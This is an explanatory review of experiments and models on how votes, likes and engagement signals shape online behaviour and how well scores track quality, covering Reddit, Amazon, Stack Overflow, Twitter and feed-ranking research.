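*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a news discussion site similar to Reddit. Between December 2010 and May 2011, the researchers gave 4,049 new comments an immediate upvote and 1,942 an immediate downvote, and left another 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*.

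The first person to view a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. If 50 in 1,000 first viewers would normally upvote, 66 would do so after an artificial upvote. By the end of the experiment, the average score of these comments was 25% higher. That was less than one extra point for the average comment, because users cast only 308,515 votes on all 101,281 comments, or about three per comment.

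The artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes to cancel the negative effect, according to MIT News. Users seemed to be correcting votes they thought unfair. They did not correct the artificial upvotes in the same way, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to MIT News that the site's users might have been positive in general, in which case other sites might not show the same asymmetry.

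Muchnik and colleagues found herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none on comments about economics, IT, "fun" or general news. With about 4,000 upvoted comments spread over seven topics, they could easily have missed a modest effect in some of them.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. For five months their software gave new posts and comments a random upvote, a random downvote or nothing, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later they recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes. The results matched the earlier ones only in part:

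| Change in average final score | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik and colleagues | +25% | No detectable change |
| Reddit posts, Glenski and Weninger | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments, Glenski and Weninger | No clear change | −37% |

Reddit users did not undo the downvotes, perhaps because they never saw the comments. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, and in a busy thread one downvote could push a new comment out of the top 200. Glenski and Weninger didn't record where the comments appeared, so they couldn't check this.

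Comments also probably went missing from their groups at different rates. Their software was equally likely to choose each treatment, yet they analysed 35,704 upvoted comments and only 28,952 untouched ones, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The three groups of posts were nearly equal in size, so the results for posts are more trustworthy.

The random vote probably made little difference to most posts, since at least half finished with a score of 2 or less. Its effect was clearest among the most successful posts. Posts given a random upvote were 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points than those given no random vote.

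### Eight versions of the same music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same music market several times to see how else things might have gone, which can't be observed on a single website. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants rated each song they listened to and could then download it.

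Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest could also see how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

The researchers measured unpredictability by calculating each song's share of the downloads in each world and comparing the worlds in pairs. A song with 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another differs by 4 percentage points. They averaged these differences over all 28 pairs and all 48 songs. Some differences would arise by chance, so the researchers also split the participants who saw no counts into two random groups, repeated this a thousand times, and compared the halves. The worlds with visible counts differed from each other more than the halves did. In every world with visible counts, downloads were also more concentrated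 on a few hits than among participants who saw no counts.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. This measure reflects those listeners' own preferences, which may differ from a music critic's. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A high count was therefore decent evidence that a song wasn't among the worst, but poor evidence that it was better than the song a few places below.

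A song that many listeners choose in one world might have come twentieth in another, but people who see only one world can easily conclude that it was bound to succeed.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants that inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although this was not true of the market as a whole.

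Downloads differ from votes because participants chose which songs to listen to, so a high download count may have led them to try a song without changing what they thought of it. Someone who upvotes a comment has usually at least had it on screen.

### Why earlier votes matter

Emil may have added his like because he inferred from the four likes that the instructions were good, or because he wanted to go along with the others, whatever he thought of the instructions. Or the four likes may have moved the post up his feed, so that he saw a post he would have liked without them.

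People who reasonably infer quality from earlier votes can all end up making the same mistake. Suppose people vote one after another on a bad comment, and each person's own impression is right 70% of the time. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two people both like it and upvote it. Even if the third dislikes it, two good impressions outweigh one bad one, so the third upvotes too. Everyone after that is in the same position and also upvotes, a pattern economists call an information cascade.

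If the first two people disagree, their votes cancel out and the next two start afresh. The bad comment eventually gets an unbroken run of upvotes about 16% of the time, since 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16. If a large group voted without seeing each other's votes, most of them would almost certainly downvote it. This example probably exaggerates how easily people follow each other, because real voters can abstain, and those in the 2013 experiment often did not follow an initial downvote.

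Greater exposure can't fully explain herding. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used did not sort comments by popularity, so the artificial upvote couldn't move a comment to a better position. In the first of the two music experiments, each participant saw the songs in random positions, and the visible download counts still made success more unequal and less predictable. In the second, the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads, and both effects grew. Greater exposure may have caused that increase, though a ranked list also makes the counts harder to ignore.

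On Reddit, votes change both the visible score and the ranking. Glenski and Weninger think their upvotes affected posts mostly by making more people see them, but their experiment could not separate the effect of the ranking from that of the score.

An upvote might also raise scores by attracting people who upvote everything, without changing anyone's mind. Muchnik and colleagues could follow the same users over time, and Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that they found little evidence of this. The artificial votes drew attention to comments and led more people to vote, but users also upvoted a larger share of the comments they voted on.

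Film ratings offer another way to separate a visible score's effect on opinion from its effect on exposure. Some recommendation sites predict how many stars a user will give a film and show the prediction while the user is rating it. The user has already found the film by then, so the prediction can't work by making it easier to find. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) found that people's ratings moved towards the displayed prediction. This affects other users too, because the site bases its later predictions on those ratings.

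None of these experiments cleanly distinguishes between voters inferring quality from a score and voters conforming to it. Researchers could tell some voters that a computer picked the displayed score at random. A random score carries no information about quality, so any remaining influence would have to come from something else, such as a habit of following the number on the screen.

Asking people why they vote may not help much. Glenski and Weninger describe a survey in which Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own.

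### What authors do after an upvote

Authors also see their scores, and may post more, less or differently as a result. In *Good Question!* (2026), Wachs, Röseler and colleagues tested this on Stack Overflow between June and October 2022. They compared 22,856 people who had newly posted questions, giving some one anonymous upvote, others two, and most none.

Within four weeks, 28.8% of the people who received upvotes had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others, a relative increase of 6.3%. The share who had answered somebody else's question was 18.4%, compared with 16.3% of the others, a relative increase of 12.9%. By twelve weeks, the increase in asking had faded, but the increase in answering was still 6.4%.

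These figures combine the people who received one upvote with those who received two. The researchers found no additional effect of the second upvote, but they say the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. They also lost about a third of the planned questions, mostly because users had deleted them, and the loss was slightly greater in the group without upvotes. Under worst-case assumptions about the lost questions, the effects of a single upvote remain positive, but the combined effects could be zero.

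An upvote on a Stack Overflow question gives the asker 10 reputation points, a large addition for the median participant, who had 15. It also moves the question up the rankings, which makes an answer more likely. Among questions that were unanswered when the experiment began, the upvotes raised the chance of getting an answer by about 8 percentage points. People who have just received help may be more willing to help others.

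Wachs and colleagues estimate that answers account for at most about 20% of the effect on asking and perhaps as much as 65% of the effect on answering, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 98%. They conclude that people asked again mostly because of the upvote itself.

If the upvote itself encourages people to ask again, it should also do so when their question already has an answer. The researchers detected no effect in that group, but they could rule out only effects larger than 5 percentage points. Since the overall effect on asking was under 2 points, the result for this group is inconclusive.

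The experiment measured whether people came back, but not the quality of their posts. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, tried to measure both on Reddit. They compared users who had a post in the top quarter of their community's scores with users who had one in the bottom half, matched on factors such as earlier scores, posting rate and common phrases in the post.

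The researchers estimated that over the next two weeks, the highly upvoted authors' posts scored 57% higher than they would have otherwise. These authors also posted 2.2% more per day, and moderators removed 2.6% fewer of their posts per day. All three effects were small compared with the ordinary variation between authors.

Encouragement may explain little of the 57%. The researchers included only authors who had no top-quarter post in the previous two weeks. Suppose one author usually gets 100 points but has had two unlucky weeks, while another usually gets 20. Their recent scores look alike, so the researchers might match them. The first author is more likely to have the next hit and to do well afterwards, even if the upvotes on the hit have no effect. The study is also partly circular because it treats later upvotes as evidence of quality. The fall in removals is better evidence because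 moderators make those decisions, but it was tiny.

Downvotes may worsen people's later behavior more than upvotes improve it. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) compared authors' later posts after their work was received well or badly, and tried to separate the quality of the text from the community's opinion of the author. Authors whose posts were received well did not improve significantly, while those whose posts were received badly wrote worse posts afterwards and posted more often. The second group also rated other people more harshly afterwards, according to Slashdot's *Data Mining Shows How Down-Voting Leads To Vicious Circle of Negative Feedback* (2014). Since people who got no feedback posted less, the researchers suggested that ignoring a bad post might work better than downvoting it.

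### Learning what gets likes

Likes can also change people's topics and tone. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes an earlier Twitter study by Brady and colleagues, which found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. Users who notice this have a reason to use more of these words.

In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, Brady and colleagues (2021) found that Twitter users who got more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Their experiments supported this finding. The users' anger could still have been sincere, because someone who is angry about ten things may learn which of them other people enjoy hearing about.

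It fits with more general evidence that people learn from likes much as they learn from other rewards. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) found this pattern in four large online datasets. In its experiment, changing how often people were rewarded changed how long they waited before posting again. But online outrage has other causes too. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review, notes that wrongdoing people learn about online tends to make them angrier than wrongdoing they witness in person.

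### How posting for likes can leave people worse off

*Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (Kanik and Hakobyan, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how authors who chase likes can end up worse off, an outcome the economists call a popularity trap.

In the model, people have fixed opinions but can post opinions they don't hold. They like a post only if it matches their real opinion. They enjoy getting likes and seeing other people like posts they agree with. They dislike seeing likes on posts they disagree with, and the further the post is from their own view, the more they dislike it.

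Suppose 100 people discuss a tax. Forty-five oppose it (−1), 45 support it (+1) and 10 are neutral (0). Each post reaches a fifth of each camp, and people like only the posts that share their position, so a neutral post gets 2 likes and a post for or against the tax gets 9. Each person sees posts from 9 supporters, 9 opponents and 2 neutral people.

We can put numbers on these feelings using values from one of the economists' illustrations. Each like on a person's own post gives them 2 points. Each like on any post they see, including their own, adds 1 point if the post matches their opinion, or subtracts 1 point for each unit of distance from their opinion if it doesn't. A neutral person who posts honestly gets 2 likes worth 3 points each, or 6 points. If the same person pretends to support the tax, they get 9 likes worth only 1 point each, because they dislike the message, for a total of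 9 points. So each neutral person does better by pretending.

But the other neutrals reason in the same way. If all ten pretend, half on each side, each of them scores as follows:

| Source of a neutral person's points | Everyone honest | All neutrals pretend |
|---|---|---|
| Their own post | 6 | 9 |
| Two other neutrals' posts | 4 | −18 |
| Supporters' and opponents' 18 posts | −162 | −162 |
| Total | −152 | −171 |

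Each neutral person gains 3 points from their own post but loses 22 because the two neutral posts they used to enjoy are gone. A neutral person who went back to being honest while the others didn't would only lose 3 points. Supporters and opponents also do worse, each falling from −58 to −63, because an extra post from the other side bothers them more than an extra post from their own side pleases them.

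The trap depends on how strongly people feel. If the distance between neutral and either side were 0.1 instead of 1, pretending would leave each neutral person about 5 points better off. When most people are neutral, as they might be during a national celebration, the few with strong opinions may instead hide them to get more likes.

Kanik and Hakobyan find that showing posts mainly to people who agree with them can reduce the temptation to fake an opinion. Suppose the platform showed each post to only five people, all of whom agreed with it. Every post, including a neutral one, would get 5 likes, so neutral people could be honest without losing likes. If the platform showed each post to up to 60 people who agreed with it, a neutral post would get 10 likes and a supportive one 45, and neutral people would start pretending to be supportive again.

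The model shows that such a trap is possible, but the economists haven't measured how often it happens. Real people also like posts for many reasons besides agreement, and a neutral person with friends like Ben would get some likes whatever they posted. Researchers could look for the trap by hiding like counts from some authors for a few months and checking whether their posts move closer to the views they give in a private survey.

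## Whether higher-scored content is better by outside standards

Early upvotes, page position and group loyalty all affect scores, but the items with the highest scores could still be the best. To find out, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the score. They have used expert tests, factual accuracy, later performance, and estimates of how people would vote if every item got the same exposure, though each of these is an incomplete measure of quality.

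A plumber could test the repair described in Maria's instructions for fixing a tap, but might not notice how easily a beginner can follow them. A fact-checker could confirm every sentence but overlook a missing step. Checking the tap a year later would show whether the repair lasted, though a badly made tap might leak even after a correct repair. Showing the post to a thousand random people without a like count would remove the advantage of a good position in the feed, but Chloe would still like it for its complaint about landlords.

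### Amazon ratings and laboratory tests

Researchers usually judge product ratings against expert tests. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that buys and tests products. The products came from 120 categories, such as bike helmets, car seats and smoke alarms, where buyers mostly want the same things.

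When two products were compared, the one with the higher Amazon rating had only a 57% chance of doing better in product tests, compared with 50% by chance, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). In about a third of product categories, products that did better in the tests tended to have lower ratings, according to an Ars Technica report that Low (2016) reposted in *User Ratings Are Unreliable*.

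Some products had too few ratings. The Fiscal Times reports 344,157 ratings in total, or about 270 per product on average, but many products may have had only a handful. Suppose one helmet deserves 0.2 stars more than another, and individual ratings of each have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. The better helmet would have the higher average about 72% of the time with 25 ratings each, and about 97% of the time with 270 each. Small samples can't fully explain the mismatch, because even when a product had many ratings that were similar, its average rating did not match the tests particularly well.

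Among products with the same test score, expensive ones and premium brands had higher ratings. Buyers may have assumed that a costly product worked well, or it may have been better in ways the tests didn't cover, such as its looks. The researchers also checked resale prices, since reliable products should keep more of their value. Amazon ratings did not predict these prices. Consumer Reports scores did better, which is some evidence that the tests measured real differences in quality.

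In one of three commentaries on the study in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters. It does for a smoke alarm, but someone buying a kettle may care more about how it looks.

Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising because buyers differ from each other and use products in different ways, ratings change over time, and the comparison had unresolved statistical problems. They also argued that buyers make better decisions when their sources of information are less correlated. This is true if the ratings contain other information the buyer wants. If the tests measure how well a helmet protects and the ratings reflect how comfortable it is, reading both is more useful than reading two sets of crash tests. But low correlation alone doesn't make ratings useful, since random numbers would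 also be uncorrelated with the tests. A buyer who mistakes a comfort rating for a safety rating is also worse off.

Many buyers do seem to make that mistake. The researchers asked people to look up pairs of products on Amazon and guess which would do better at Consumer Reports. Participants relied heavily on the average rating, even when few customers had rated the product. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) replied in *Star wars* that performance does matter, but they agreed with the third commentator, Kozinets, that they had studied only a small part of what consumers experience.

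*Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) notes that most Amazon reviewers write without being asked, and suggests checking whether reviews prompted by email come closer to expert scores.

The result seems to hold beyond Amazon's American site and Consumer Reports. In *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, Köcher and Köcher (2018) also found little agreement between Amazon ratings and test scores from Stiftung Warentest, a German testing organisation. According to their university, TU Dortmund, the test winner also had the best average Amazon rating in 69 of 224 categories, or 31%. How bad that is depends on the number of products per category, since picking one at random would be right 33% of the time with three products but only 10% with ten. The agreement also weakened the longer a product had been on the market.

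Expectations are one reason honest ratings can rank products wrongly. Meister and Reinholtz (2022) argue in *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not* that people rate a product against what they expected of it. A guest may give a cheap room five stars for being clean and a luxury suite four because breakfast was slow, without thinking the cheap room was better. Expectations can't explain the brand effect on Amazon, however, because people presumably expect more of a premium brand, which should lower its ratings.

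### Popularity and quality on Reddit and Hacker News

Links have no laboratory tests to compare their scores with, so Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, estimated the quality of articles on Reddit and on Hacker News, where users post and upvote links, mostly about technology. He defined an article's quality as the score it would have received if the same number of people had seen every article, without any vote or comment counts.

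Exposure made a large difference to upvotes on Hacker News. Stoddard compared articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. They had done equally well so far, so the page they landed on depended mostly on which other articles were around at the time. Those that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

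To separate quality from exposure, Stoddard recorded the position and votes of each article every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. His full model multiplies four factors:

expected new votes = position × quality × age × current score.

Articles move up and down the list, so comparing the votes they receive in different places shows how much position affects votes. Suppose four times as many people look at place 5 as at place 30. In ten minutes, one article gets 12 votes in place 5 and another of the same age and score gets 6 in place 30. The second article got half the votes from a quarter of the audience, so the model rates it twice as good.

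Stoddard tested the method on the music market experiment. Using only data from participants who saw download counts, the model predicted how often those who didn't see them would download each song. Its predictions were too low overall but closely proportional to the actual numbers.

He then ranked articles by estimated quality and by actual score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.

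| Site or community | Correlation between quality and score |
|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 |
| r/videos | 0.63 |
| r/pics | 0.63 |
| r/news | 0.59 |
| Music market | 0.57 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 |

Articles of similar quality could end up with very different scores, but mediocre ones rarely became the most popular and very good ones rarely did badly. Stoddard concluded that quality and popularity were generally more closely related than in the music market, although the relation was only slightly stronger on r/news and was weaker on r/worldnews.

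The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because both rankings use the same votes. A lucky run of upvotes would raise an article's estimated quality as well as its popularity. The correlations also leave out articles that hardly anyone noticed. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Even if the site ordered those 1,500 well, some of the best submissions may never have reached the ranking.

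Reddit users seem to overlook good links, at least for a while. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research, reports Gilbert's finding that users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Some of these links become popular when people repost them. Stoddard looked at the top tenth of posts on r/videos in 2012 and found that only 59% of the videos with over a million YouTube views had become popular on their first submission. The others needed at least one more submission, which a video without determined fans might never get.

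Giving all content equal exposure removes luck from the scores, but they still reflect voters' tastes and mistakes. If people upvote an article for its headline, as many Reddit users apparently do, a great headline is enough to earn it a high score.

### News quality and engagement

For news, researchers can use accuracy as the standard. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) examined 10,966,502 posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn.

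Checking the facts in millions of articles would be impractical, so the researchers used quality scores for the sites that published them. The scores came from an existing list that combined six sets of ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics, with statistical estimates for missing ratings, into a score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 sites. Infowars scores near 0, Fox News near 0.5, and the BBC and Reuters near 1. Each article gets its site's score, so an accurate Infowars article counts as low quality. Right-leaning sites tend to get lower scores, which might reflect the experts' own politics, but politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate sites in much the same way.

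The researchers compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user, because differences between users can hide the effect of quality on likes. Suppose Nora has a large following and averages 100 likes when she links to a good site and 107 when she links to a bad one. Paul has few followers and averages 10 likes for a good link and 10.7 for a bad one. Nora posts 90 good links and 10 bad ones, while Paul posts 10 good links and 90 bad ones. Across both users, good links average 91 likes and bad links about 20, so good links look more popular even though each user gets 7% more likes for a bad one.

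Mosleh and colleagues found a difference of roughly 7% in combined likes and reshares between a user's links to the lowest-quality sites and the same user's links to the highest-quality ones. The association went in the same direction on all seven platforms.

Comparing posts by the same person removes the effect of follower counts and other stable differences between people, but not the effect of differences between the posts. For example, someone might write a livelier comment above an Infowars link than above a Reuters one. We also learn little from the comparison about people who share only one kind of site.

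Ranking software doesn't fully explain the result, since the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. On X, the only one of the seven platforms with data on views, lower-quality links also got more views, but link quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement. The researchers suggest that users may prefer news that is novel, negative or moralising. However, the pattern came more from low engagement with well-known outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* than from unusually high engagement with low-quality sites. Paywalls did not explain it. Perhaps many followers had already seen those outlets' stories elsewhere, in which case the lack of a like would be weak evidence of what they thought of the story.

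The association is also very small. When a site's quality rose by one standard deviation, engagement (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a site's quality from the number of likes and reshares on a post that links to it, and avoiding popular posts would hardly make them better informed. High-quality news received far more engagement in total because people shared much more of it.

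### Answers that programmers can test

Votes might do better on computer code, since programmers on Stack Overflow can run an answer before voting on it. Security is a hard test of this idea. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) compared 785 answers containing secure code with 644 containing insecure code. The insecure answers typically scored 14, and the secure ones 5.

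The insecure answers also had more views (36,508 versus 18,713), but this explains only part of the difference in scores, because they gained about 0.38 points per thousand views, compared with 0.27 for the secure answers. Some of the insecure answers may have been older and followed advice that experts still accepted at the time.

Running the code shows a programmer whether it works, but not whether an attacker could break it. Similarly, Ana could see that her tap had stopped leaking, but not that the repair might fail within a month. Insecure code often works, so high scores could still be a good guide to which code works.

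Voters also respond to signals other than the code. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a finding by Gantayat and colleagues that once an answer had been accepted, people voted for it over alternatives whose scores had been similar or higher. The person who asked the question chooses which answer to accept, and may know less about the subject than anyone else in the discussion.

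Such findings can become outdated quickly. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six studies of code security with more recent data and got significantly different results for four of them. One reason is that users edit answers. A piece of code posted in January 2013 still had three weaknesses in December 2018, but an edit had fixed two of them by July 2020. Votes remain after an edit, so part of an answer's score may come from votes on an earlier version.

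The newer data were less reassuring for C and C++, with a larger share of the code vulnerable than before. The findings of two studies on misused cryptography in Java still held, perhaps because few users know enough to spot and fix such errors. The 2019 comparison of scores was not among the six studies, so the gap between 14 and 5 may have changed.

Comments can be more informative than votes about whether code is secure. *SOSecure* (2025) is a system that helps language models repair code using Stack Overflow discussions in which users' comments point out vulnerabilities. An expert who spots a security hole can cast only one downvote, but can explain the problem to everyone who reads the comments.

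### Conditions that help votes track quality

More votes make the majority more accurate only if voters are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 101 people vote independently on which of two pieces of code is safer. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the less safe code looks neater and each person's chance falls to 45%, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger crowd would be right even less often.

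Averaging everyone's ratings together can waste the judgement of experienced voters, who should be more likely to be right. *The Good, the Bad and the Picky* used data from the film sites IMDb and MovieLens, and treated people who had rated more films as more experienced. These people tended to choose better films to rate, as measured by Academy Awards and nominations, among other things. They also rated more than 98% of films more strictly than novices did, so better films tended to have stricter raters.

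For example, suppose novices would give film A 8 out of 10 and film B 7.5, and experienced raters would give each film a point less. Both groups prefer A, but if 80% of A's raters are experienced and only 20% of B's are, A averages 7.2 and B 7.3. When the researchers corrected for differences in strictness, the order changed in more than 8% of comparisons between films, and the corrected ratings agreed better with awards and other outside measures.

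Group conflict can change scores even when quality stays the same. Mosleh and colleagues found that both conservative and liberal news got more engagement on platforms where most news had the same leaning. The same article could therefore score well on Truth Social and poorly on Bluesky. Stoddard's measure counts whatever a community's voters like as quality, including articles they like for partisan reasons, so group conflict is not a good explanation for the low correlations on r/news and r/worldnews.

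These studies suggest that scores are most trustworthy on sites like specialist programming forums, where experienced members can test each answer, new answers get a fair chance to be seen, and the result has no bearing on anyone's politics. Even there, a score is good evidence only about the things members can check before they vote.

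## Clicks compared with what people say they want

Researchers can also judge clicks against what the same people say they want, since a product can do badly in an expert's tests and still be what its buyer wanted. Dev liked Maria's repair instructions because he wanted his feed to show more repairs and less football, but he may still watch every football clip that comes up. If he does, the platform will have one like for repairs and an hour of viewing for football, and will probably show him more football.

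Most of the research on this question deals with engagement in general, which includes viewing time and replies as well as likes.

### A user with two selves

A platform that judges what users want by how long they stay is like a party host who judges what guests want by how much they eat. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the guest had eaten a bowl of salad instead, the host would probably be right to refill it.

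The researchers model this mathematically and assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users' behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

The user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and looks at posts one at a time. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

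- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time that one post takes.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. The researchers call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user carries on only while the impulsive self wants more, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average. These extra posts are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost W each. So, on average,

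session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user doesn't visit at all.

Suppose v is 1.5 points, W is 1 point and q is 0.9. The reflective self wants 10 posts and gains half a point from each. As the posts become more moreish, the averages change as follows:

| Moreishness (p) | Extra posts | Session length | Value to the user |
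|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | 0 | 0 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the user spends 40% more time on the platform and gets 80% less value from it. With p at 0.9, a visit would last 19 posts and leave the user 4 points worse off, so they quit. If a platform kept raising p, sessions would grow steadily longer until the user suddenly went "cold turkey". Sessions are longest just before the user quits, at 15 posts, when a visit is worth nothing to them.

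The platform can't detect the problem from session length. Suppose the posts don't appeal to the impulsive self at all, but q is a little higher, so the reflective self wants 13 posts instead of 10. Sessions are then as long as they were with p at 0.75, but each session is worth 6.5 points instead of 2.

Moreish posts can also be good for people, since a funny post may appeal to both selves. Suppose v rises by 0.04 whenever p rises by 0.1. The user now does best with p at 0.5, which gives sessions of 11 posts worth 6 points. A platform that maximised session length would keep raising p until sessions averaged about 18.6 posts and were again worth nothing.

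### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best content for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content, keep the reflective self interested for longer while giving less value per post, or both. Moreish content creates an impulse to keep going, but the second condition can hold even for someone with no impulses. For example, Maria could explain how to fix a leaking tap in one video or spread the explanation over ten. Someone with a leaking tap would watch all ten, but would have preferred the single video.

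Engagement is a good guide to what people want on reflection if none of the content is very moreish and all posts are about equally valuable. People then stay longer mostly because they think the content is worth their time. A site with only repair instructions might come close to meeting these conditions, but a feed that mixes news, jokes and football probably doesn't.

The researchers suggest that platforms use surveys to learn which situation they are in. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to make people less satisfied, the platform should rely less on engagement. The surveys need to compare different versions of the feed, because comparing long and short sessions on the same feed can mislead. In the example with p at 0.75, the model implies that sessions of 20 posts are worth about 3.3 points on average and sessions of 5 posts almost nothing. This is because the longest sessions are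 mostly ones in which the reflective self stayed interested. Long sessions therefore look good on this feed, even though its moreishness has cut the value of an average visit from 5 points to 2.

A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the same example, they wanted to see 10 posts and saw 13. A large difference suggests that the content is very moreish, but minimizing the difference would be a poor goal, since it is also zero for someone who never visits.

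The model simplifies by assuming that users correctly predict how much a visit will be worth and get nothing from posts they see after the reflective self has had enough. The numbers in these examples are invented, so they don't show how moreish any real feed is. The model also treats engagement as time spent, but pressing like is a separate decision. Still, the young adults surveyed by Sumner, Hayes and colleagues described likes as more automatic than reactions, so some likes may come from the impulsive self too.

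### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied whether people also preferred the tweets this ranking selected.

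In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets in their ranked timelines. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Each participant then answered questions about these roughly twenty tweets in random order.

The newest-first timeline controlled for people's choice of whom to follow, since someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets under any ranking. But people might prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow, in which case a ranking that favours anger would give them what they want. The researchers therefore asked participants about each tweet, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Participants could answer yes, no or indifferent.

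The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets alone), took a stronger ideological position (0.24) and were more hostile towards a political out-group (0.24). Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether users come back. Participants did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

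Participants nevertheless wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

Both differences are small. If yes counts as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, the standard deviation can't be more than 1. A fall of 0.18 standard deviations therefore equals at most 18 in every 100 answers changing from yes to indifferent, and a rise of 0.06 equals at most 6 changing from indifferent to yes. The overall result is evidence against the idea that engagement has nothing to do with what people want. But showing the newest tweets first is an easy standard to beat, since the tweets aren't chosen to suit the reader. By users' own account, an elaborate ranking system that kept them on the site for longer was only slightly better.

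The political result would make sense if people reply to tweets that annoy them or keep looking at those tweets. In April 2023, Twitter's formula predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Of the participants, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. They also had to judge every tweet, whereas someone scrolling through a timeline can skip most of them. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, but some of those who remained may have been tired by the twentieth tweet.

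### Users' values and what X favours

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their general values instead of their opinions of individual posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, balanced by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and conformity to rules. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model trained on people's judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

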